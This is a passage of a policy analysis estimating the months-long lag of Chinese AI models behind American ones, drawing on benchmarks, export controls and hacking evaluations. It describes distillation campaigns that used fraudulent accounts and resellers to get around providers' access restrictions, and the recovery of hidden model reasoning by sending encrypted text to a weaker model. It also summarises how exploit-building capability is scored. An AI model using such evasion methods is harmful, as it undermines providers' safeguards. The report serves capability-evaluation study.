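CAISI's table is only weak evidence that DeepSeek trained to the test. If DeepSeek had done this much more than OpenAI, an OpenAI model with a similar score on the public software benchmark should beat V4 Pro on the private one. GPT-5.4 mini nearly matched V4 Pro on the public benchmark (73% to 74%), but V4 Pro scored slightly higher on the private one, PortBench (44% to 41%). A simpler explanation is that PortBench is better at separating strong models from middling ones. In that case it still belongs in the estimate, because it measures a difference that easier tests miss.

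The hacking result has a different weakness, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive puzzles and estimated the full score statistically. CTF-Archive is public, though, so others can repeat the test.

Some critics distrust CAISI because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Working under a secretary who makes such claims, CAISI could be tempted to choose tests that favour American companies.

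CAISI took some precautions against this. It committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, though readers have to take its word for that. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a fault in its set-up. It also reported a finding that favours DeepSeek, that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks in its cost comparison. Epoch's results are more reassuring, because Epoch is not a government body and used mostly different data. It found a lag of six months for the same period under its stricter rule. Bias might explain a month or two of CAISI's figure, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

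DeepSeek's own results suggest a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. These results may be accurate, since CAISI also found V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science. But DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and its report does not include the ones on which CAISI found V4 Pro weakest.

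Independent testing has also found larger lags than other Chinese developers' claims suggested. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were two months old or less, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, its published benchmarks seemed to show that the model had caught up with American models released one to seven weeks earlier. scaling01 looked beyond those benchmarks and found a lag of about five months. A developer's launch-day comparison is probably best treated as a lower limit on the lag.

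### Whether the lag is growing

In its text, CAISI puts the American lead at "roughly 8 months" and gives no earlier figure for comparison. It does not claim that the gap was widening, though some readers concluded this from its chart, which has a separate trend line for each country.

*Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published the day before CAISI's evaluation, described both sides as advancing. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 on the Artificial Analysis index. Among open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi tied for first at 54, and V4 Pro scored 52. If this ranking is right, V4 Pro was slightly behind the best Chinese models at the time, so China trailed by somewhat less than V4 Pro did.

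In *Prediction*, the AI company Doubleword calculated the lag for several datasets in months rather than points. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of just under five months, and that average barely changed over the whole period. But the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while in most other datasets it grew moderately. Depending on the measure, the data could support either a steady five-month lag or a forecast that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December 2026. That date has passed, and the best closed models are still well ahead.

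SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks the lag is shrinking. It divides recent history into eras, each beginning when a leading laboratory makes an advance that others then copy. Its *Are Open Models Catching Up* reports that open models have matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. The lag behind the newest closed model could still have stayed the same, because the leaders also improve faster within each era. Epoch's estimate rose from three months to four, but the change is too small, and the two periods too different, to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On this evidence, the lag has been fairly stable since 2024, and it varies more between fields than over time.

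The size of the lag is also less disputed than it seems. yaroslavvb calculated from Artificial Analysis's scores that GLM-5.2 trails by 3.4 months, while CAISI's comparison implies six months. The first estimate matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and the second with GPT-5.2. OpenAI released those two models less than three months apart, so a modest disagreement about ability can almost double the estimated lag.

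### Why preference rankings show a gap of a few per cent

Arena, a public website, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who enter a request and pick the better of two unnamed models' answers. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found a gap of only a few per cent between the Arena scores of American and Chinese models. This seems hard to reconcile with a lag of six or eight months.

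The percentage means very little because Arena's ratings are like chess ratings, where only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Suppose the best American model has a rating of 1,500 and the best Chinese model 1,455, which is 3% lower. On the usual formula, the American model should win about 56% of the votes between them. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points higher, the same votes would have produced a gap of 1.8%.

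Another difference is that Arena measures which answers people prefer, while benchmarks such as PortBench measure only whether the work succeeds. Arena's visitors mostly enter requests that take a short answer, and good models from either country handle many of these well. Visitors usually vote without testing the code or checking every fact. Failing partway through long tasks therefore does little to lower the Arena score of a model that writes well. Benchmark designers choose tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

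The two kinds of measure can give very different results for the same model, as they did for Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking and ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old at the time, Fable 5 was five weeks old and GPT-5.6 Sol was one week old. Kimi K3 therefore had no lag in votes on front-end coding, but it was four to six months behind on Epoch's index. Front-end work is unusually easy to judge by eye, so it isn't surprising that a model would do best there.

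A small percentage gap can also amount to a lag of months on ordinary benchmarks. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported in July 2026 that open models performed within 3% of the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also took its headline from a Mozilla report.

The benchmarks that count completed work are more informative about the spread of hacking ability, because an intrusion either succeeds or fails regardless of how good the model's explanations are.

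### Estimates since Kimi K3

After Kimi K3's release on 16 July 2026, analysts said the model could narrow the gap with the US within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Until then, Axios noted, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the gap was six to twelve months.

The best available estimate of Kimi K3's lag is still scaling01's four to six months. CAISI seems to have published no general figure, because its joint test with UK AISI covered only hacking. In September, Epoch reported results from a new benchmark of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Furniture assembly is a narrow skill, but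 developers had little chance to prepare for a new test, and the longer lag fits the pattern in CAISI's results.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reported that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index run by Artificial Analysis, whose *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page lists it fourth out of 215 models, with a score of 55. This rank doesn't show how long ago an American model reached the same level.

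The only estimate in months of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag comes from a much weaker source. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it at 93 days, or about three months, on the Progress Index, but names neither the index's publisher nor the American model. The article also gives Kimi K3.1 Pro an Artificial Analysis score of 46 to 47, not 55, and places it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, which might explain the two scores, but EconoTimes doesn't address the difference. The article also reports that Amazon's model Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5, so on this index Moonshot trailed its target by less time than one large American company trailed another.

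As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are probably four to six months behind the best public American ones in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be only three months behind, though the evidence for this is poor. On long or unfamiliar tasks, a gap of six to eight months seems more realistic. All these figures leave out models that the American companies have not released, which Epoch AI lists as another reason its estimate may be too short.

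The 2026 figures in the table below don't establish that the lag shrank from eight months to three in half a year, though they might suggest it. Almost every row uses a different set of tests or a different rule for deciding when a Chinese model has matched an American one. Several figures also date from the day a Chinese model came out, when the lag is at its shortest.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
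|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek, cited by CAISI | April 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | 2 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, average for January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
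| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4, on Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, four fields | 6 (from release dates) |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 6.1 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly only | 7 |
| EconoTimes | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and an unnamed American model | 3 |

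## What keeps the lag at months and what could change it

Since 2024 Chinese developers have stayed roughly half a year behind the American frontier, even as the frontier has moved faster. The steady lag suggests that the forces widening it, such as having fewer chips, have roughly balanced those narrowing it, such as having so much to copy. Several of these forces changed at once in the autumn of 2026.

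### Why coming second is cheaper

The first company to reach a new level of capability pays for the failed experiments as well as the successful one, and a follower can skip many of the failures. OpenAI kept the training method for its first reasoning model secret, but the model's release showed other developers that the idea worked and was worth spending on. DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later. DeepSeek published its method along with the weights, so the next company didn't have to work it out.

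Much of the training data is public too. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in the AI newsletter Interconnects the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, argues that developers can greatly improve a model's coding with public data such as GitHub code, which is less true of medicine or law. Its guess is that most hacking skill comes from being extremely good at coding, though it leaves open how much specialist knowledge went into Mythos Preview.

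The model size needed to reach a given level of capability also shrinks over time. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 127.7 in July 2024. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion, scored 130.7 in March 2025. The margins of error overlap widely, so the scores are best read as roughly equal, but Gemma 3 is one-fifteenth the size. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, released in November 2026 with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

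But the leaders get these savings too, and can spend them on training better models. Falling costs explain how a follower can afford to reach last year's level, but not why it gets there within months. American companies and officials attribute much of that speed to distillation.

### What distillation can supply

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many requests to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique legitimate and widely used, since AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts.

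A few million answers are very little text compared with the trillions of words used in the first stage of training a large model. Distillation is more useful in the later stages, when the model learns to reason through problems or carry out long tasks, because good examples of such work are scarce and expensive.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of getting around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they used resellers who spread the traffic across accounts, so that banning one achieved little. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. The later accusations involved far more traffic.

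| Date of accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million |

The June figure comes from a letter described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* and covers 22 April to 5 June. The larger Alibaba figure covers May to July, so the two overlap and can't be added. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude, some containing sensitive information, and training on its replies.

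### How good the evidence is

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The claims are specific, and it is hard to imagine an innocent explanation for all of them. But Anthropic described the records without publishing them, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it cited their conduct as a reason for tighter export controls, which it already supported.

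Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* notes that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at about the same time as Anthropic. Some evidence also comes from outside the companies. American developers usually hide a model's full reasoning, which would be especially useful to a competitor, and give the customer an encrypted copy. Eight researchers from seven institutions recovered this reasoning by sending the encrypted text to a weaker model that lacked newer protections. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, their paper suggested that Moonshot may have obtained reasoning in this way and also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The paper makes the companies' accusations more plausible but does not prove them.

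The strongest evidence may come from people close to the Chinese companies. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that relies on such sources. One said that new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot's work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Another partly blamed the safeguards for the delay to Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which had been due in November. The sources are anonymous, but they had no obvious reason to invent a dependence on American models.

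The American government made its own accusation on 22 July 2026, six days after Kimi K3 came out. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model. He gave no details of that information in the statement as Reuters quoted it. Claude Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Kimi K3 appeared, which is too short a time to build a model of 2.8 trillion parameters around Fable's answers but long enough to use them in the last stages of training.

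The main public reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The spokesperson said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none of those companies. The spokesperson also cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as a sign of China's own ability, though distillation would also produce a short interval. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June or September, and neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately responded in November.

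The double-standard complaint is partly fair, since everyone in the industry distils. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House has tried to address it by distinguishing legitimate distillation, which Kratsios called vital to open innovation, from covert, large-scale copying.

Several Chinese companies probably trained on Claude's answers without permission, but how much this helped them is far less clear. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on such training. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the ranking site Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance just by learning from American ones. The traffic figures give his view some support. MiniMax allegedly made over 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet in May CAISI called DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable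 Chinese model it had tested. Anthropic may have missed some of DeepSeek's traffic, but the amount of copying is evidently a poor guide to a model's quality.

### Whether distillation leaves hacking skill behind

If Chinese models do owe much to distillation, they might inherit more general skill than hacking skill, for reasons given in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and very little exploit development. A model trained on it would do well on general benchmarks and badly on exploits, as Kimi K3 did. Testers measured the American models with these filters switched off, so their results include abilities that someone copying the public version could hardly reach.

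The skills Anthropic named in its February accusations fit this account. It listed coding, reasoning and the use of tools over long tasks, and did not mention hacking.

Chinese models are broadly no further behind at hacking than at other things, though they should be if the explanation held for hacking in general. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months at hacking, close to the four to six months that seem likely for Chinese models in general ability. AISI also found that the hacking lag was six to ten months at the start of 2025 and had since shrunk, while American companies were adding safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro took only four months to match Mythos 5 on simulated networks.

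Chinese models may be weak at building exploits simply because they are weaker at most of the hardest tasks. V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by about as much on hacking as on abstract puzzles and program translation, where no filter blocks answers. Moonshot's own filtering of its training data could also have contributed.

A narrower version of the idea may still be true. Perhaps a distiller can use harmless requests to collect the tool-use and long-task skills needed to attack a network step by step, but the filters withhold the knowledge needed to turn a browser flaw into an exploit. That would fit the results for Kimi K3, which completed a simulated network attack but did not build a full exploit for Chrome. A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same teacher's answers, but include exploit work for only one. Until someone runs that test, it would be unwise to rely on American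 companies' safeguards to keep hacking skill out of Chinese models.

### Chips, experiments and secrecy

The clearest constraint on Chinese developers is a shortage of computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. Having too few chips limits both the size of the final training run and the number of ideas a company can try beforehand. Many methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a developer with few spare chips must either use them to test an idea at large scale or risk adopting it without that test. Developers also need the same chips to run their models for customers.

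The restrictions have not kept all advanced chips from Chinese companies. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including the advanced Blackwell generation. This confirms part of what Kratsios alleged in July. He had also said that Moonshot acquired servers with GB300 chips, which are Blackwell chips, and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to such chips that month.

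Many Chinese companies rent time on the chips in other countries instead of importing them. According to BIS (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, or a smaller number of newer ones.

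Interconnects guesses that running one very large model takes on the order of 100 H100s. Under the limit, a Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power abroad to serve customers, but not enough to train a model like Kimi K3 in a reasonable time. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones, which would help more with experiments than with a single large training run. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the rule has not yet had its full effect.

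Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains on chips it rents abroad. Constantin reports that if it lost that access entirely, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. A twelve-month interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag even if each model came out as close to the frontier as before, because its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Other Chinese developers could fill the gap. Z.ai has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, although The Business Times reports that the new rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027 too.

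If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell why, because the chip rule and the stronger safeguards against distillation arrived within months of each other.

Secrecy also slows other developers. Early language-model research was mostly published, but the leading companies now say little about how they train their best models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data on how fast its models were improving, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because publishing it could speed up other developers.

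### When the leaders speed up

In the redacted *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

If the leader speeds up, its lead in points can grow for some time before the lag in months does. Suppose the American leader gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index and a Chinese follower is six months, or 7 points, behind. The leader then doubles its pace to 28 points a year while the follower continues at 14.

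| Time since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 143 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 months | 164 | 150 | 14 | 6 |
| 12 months | 178 | 157 | 21 | 9 |
| 24 months | 206 | 171 | 35 | 15 |

For the first six months the lag stays the same, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before speeding up. Meanwhile the score gap doubles to 14 points. If the follower then doubles its pace too, the lag stays at six months and the gap stops growing. A lag that stays constant beyond the first six months therefore means that the follower has also accelerated.

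The lag in months has shrunk even as the gap in scores has grown. At the end of May 2024, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was 6.8 points behind the best American one, and Chinese developers had taken 14 months to match GPT-4. By December 2025, the lag had fallen to about eight months, but the score gap had grown to 8.7 points.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours for the best public models. At that rate, a model six months behind would manage tasks about a third as long, or eight and a half hours. At the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated in early 2025, a model with the same lag would manage tasks of about 15 hours.

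Whether Chinese companies speed up too depends on what causes the acceleration. If all it takes is a model that is good enough at AI research, they will speed up once their own models reach the level Anthropic's had, after a delay equal to the lag. It could come sooner, since they have already found ways to use Claude from China. The last acceleration, which came with reasoning models, spread to China, where DeepSeek soon had a reasoning model of its own.

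But automated researchers still need chips, both to run on and for their experiments. A company with ten times the computing power can test ten times as many of their ideas, and that advantage becomes more valuable when AI can produce ideas easily. The leader can also use its best model before anyone else can, and each week of that head start matters more when progress is faster. Interconnects had already predicted in April that the best open-weight models would fall behind closed ones in overall ability.

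Automated research seems more likely to lengthen the lag than to shorten it, particularly if the new chip rule holds. The short lags measured for Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are weak evidence against this, because they reflect past conditions.

### Closed Chinese models and China's export controls

Chinese developers may also choose to share less. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, but Epoch's table also lists Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, both from 2025, as closed. Keeping Qwen3-Max closed made little difference at the time, because it scored 145.3 on the index, the same as an open-weight Qwen model released two months earlier. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed will matter more if it is well ahead of every Chinese model with public weights.

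Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for the developer to recover the cost of training, because any hosting company can then sell access to the model. But it also wins customers abroad who would never send their data to a Chinese server. China's commerce ministry noted in July that nearly 200 American startups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

The Chinese government may soon have a say in these decisions. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The government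 said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

The exemption would not cover new releases. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, but officials could still stop a model before its weights go online. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

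## The lag on separate hacking skills

Chinese models are no further behind at common hacking tasks than in general ability, and they may be slightly closer. The most direct comparison is CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. The model was about six months behind in general ability, but its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

Hacking had been a relative weakness the year before, when CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking level with GPT-5 in mathematics but far behind it in hacking. Kimi K2 Thinking also trailed Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released more than five months earlier. It scored 50.5% to Opus 4's 66.7% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can attack web applications with known flaws, and 40.0% to 46.9% on the Cybench challenges.

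### AISI's short tasks

AISI's July study gives the most detailed evidence on common skills. It used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking weak encryption and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them:

| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
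|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the best hacking models four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both lags are shorter than the six to ten months AISI found through most of 2025.

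GLM-5.2 kept pace with the February models at all four difficulty levels, but the evidence is much stronger for the easy levels than for the hardest. Of the 70 tasks, 43 are at the two lowest levels. Only eight are at the expert level, so solving one more or one fewer changes a model's score there by 12.5 percentage points.

The models that GLM-5.2 matched also predate the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Testers needed harder tasks to find out whether Chinese developers could make the same jump.

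### Kimi K3 on ExploitBench

The 41 Chrome flaws in Kimi K3's test make up ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and one of the hardest available. All are in V8, the browser's engine for web code. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

Each flaw has 16 flags to collect. A model earns the first flags by reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. Later ones require reading and writing the program's memory at will, then taking control of what the program does next. The last stage is full code execution, which Kimi K3 never reached. A model's score is the percentage of all flags that it collects.

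When UK AISI and CAISI ran the test in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

A score of 32% is about five of the 16 flags for each flaw. Kimi K3 could often make a start, but a crash is of little use to an attacker who wants to take over a computer, so the partial credit makes the practical difference look smaller than it was.

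These results give only a minimum for the lag. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, scored 57.2% in CAISI's slightly earlier run of ExploitBench, so an American model had passed Kimi K3's level at least three months before Kimi K3 came out. For full code execution, the lag was still growing in July because Kimi K3 had not achieved it.

### Why one benchmark leaves a wide margin of error

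Bad luck can't explain Kimi K3's score of zero. A model with a 7% chance of full code execution on each flaw would fail on all 41 only about one time in twenty, and the best American models succeeded on nearly half. The result is solid evidence that Kimi K3 trails those models at writing exploits for V8.

It is much weaker evidence about hacking in general, because all 41 flaws are in one program, and a model could be bad at attacking browsers but good at attacking websites or breaking encryption. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so its score on their overall hacking scale has a wide margin of error.

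Scores from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of benchmark can matter. The scores are percentages. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the set of hacking puzzles that CAISI also used for V4 Pro.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 is far behind Mythos Preview and almost level with Opus 4.8, but on the puzzles it is at least as good as Mythos Preview and 22 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Anyone judging by ExploitBench alone would have badly underrated GPT-5.5 at solving puzzles. The wide margin of error for Kimi K3 allows for the possibility that it might be just as uneven, in either direction.

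### GLM-5.3 closes much of the gap

Kimi K3's result was out of date within weeks. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3's score was more than double GLM-5.2's from two months earlier.

Z.ai ran the test itself, but others have since confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted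 in April that this ability would spread, so it had some interest in that conclusion. But the finding agrees with the Japanese one, and it doesn't flatter Anthropic, because it means a competitor has matched an ability Anthropic had called exceptional.

GLM-5.3's score is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which suggests a lag of four to five months in building exploits. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and CAISI ran the benchmark separately, and GLM-5.2's score varied from 21% to 24% between two official runs. The score also counts partial progress, so it doesn't show how many flaws GLM-5.3 exploited to achieve full code execution.

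Still, it now seems likely that Chinese developers can train models to build exploits. GLM-5.3 also weakens the suggestion that filters on American models had kept this skill from spreading through distillation. Either the filters let enough answers through, or Z.ai didn't need the ones they blocked.

### Rating tasks by the time an expert needs

In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's time horizon measure, with the same 50% success rate, to hacking tasks alone.

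The study used 291 tasks, and ten professional security experts helped calibrate the time estimates for them. According to 4o4-ai's summary of an account in Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI*, the tasks span seven benchmarks and range from turning plain instructions into computer commands to crashing real software through a known flaw. The oldest model, GPT-2 from 2019, could handle tasks that take an expert 30 seconds. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, could handle tasks that take about three hours.

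According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models also lagged by 5.7 months, a figure based on Z.ai's GLM-5. The match is probably a coincidence, but it means GLM-5 was one doubling behind the leading models. It could therefore handle tasks about half as long as they could, or roughly an hour and a half of expert work.

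Using a stricter standard of 80% success, UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, close to Lyptus's figure. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend.

The horizons depend heavily on method. The Lyptus study extends work by Sean Peters, who estimated in June 2025 that the best models could complete hacking tasks that take people only six minutes. Getting from six minutes to the Lyptus study's three hours takes five doublings, but the two sets of models were eight months apart, enough for fewer than two doublings at the pace either study found. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the studies were done. Peters gave each model a single attempt, relied heavily on AI to estimate how long people would take, and drew all the longer tasks from hacking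 competitions.

An estimate of the lag is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because errors in the time estimates affect leader and follower alike. But it still depends on giving every model a large enough token budget. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress, which is longer than the lag the study was trying to measure.

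### What being ahead of trend means for the lag

Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend on its hacking index, and attributed much of that jump to a few tests, including ExploitBench and the larger ExploitGym. ExploitGym tests models on 898 software flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and switches off the standard defences that ExploitBench leaves on. The 90% interval is wide, from three to thirteen months, probably in part because the estimate relies on so few hard tests.

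The seven months measure how far Mythos Preview is ahead of the past pace of leading models, not how far it is ahead of Chinese models. At that pace, leading models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, and a follower five months behind the trend would have reached it in about April 2027. Even at the bottom of Epoch's interval, the follower would have needed until December 2026.

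GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in August, at least at building exploits. Like Mythos Preview, it seems to have jumped ahead of its own trend, and Mythos Preview's exceptional result seems not to have extended the American lead by much. One model's result on one skill doesn't establish a rule, though, and Mythos 5 was already well ahead of GLM-5.3 on the same test.

### Whether testers get the best out of open models

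Some people who use Chinese models for security work think the official tests underrate the models. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting the model's best performance through instructions, tools and computing budget. AISI partly agrees, saying its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do because it made no special effort to tune the tests for them.

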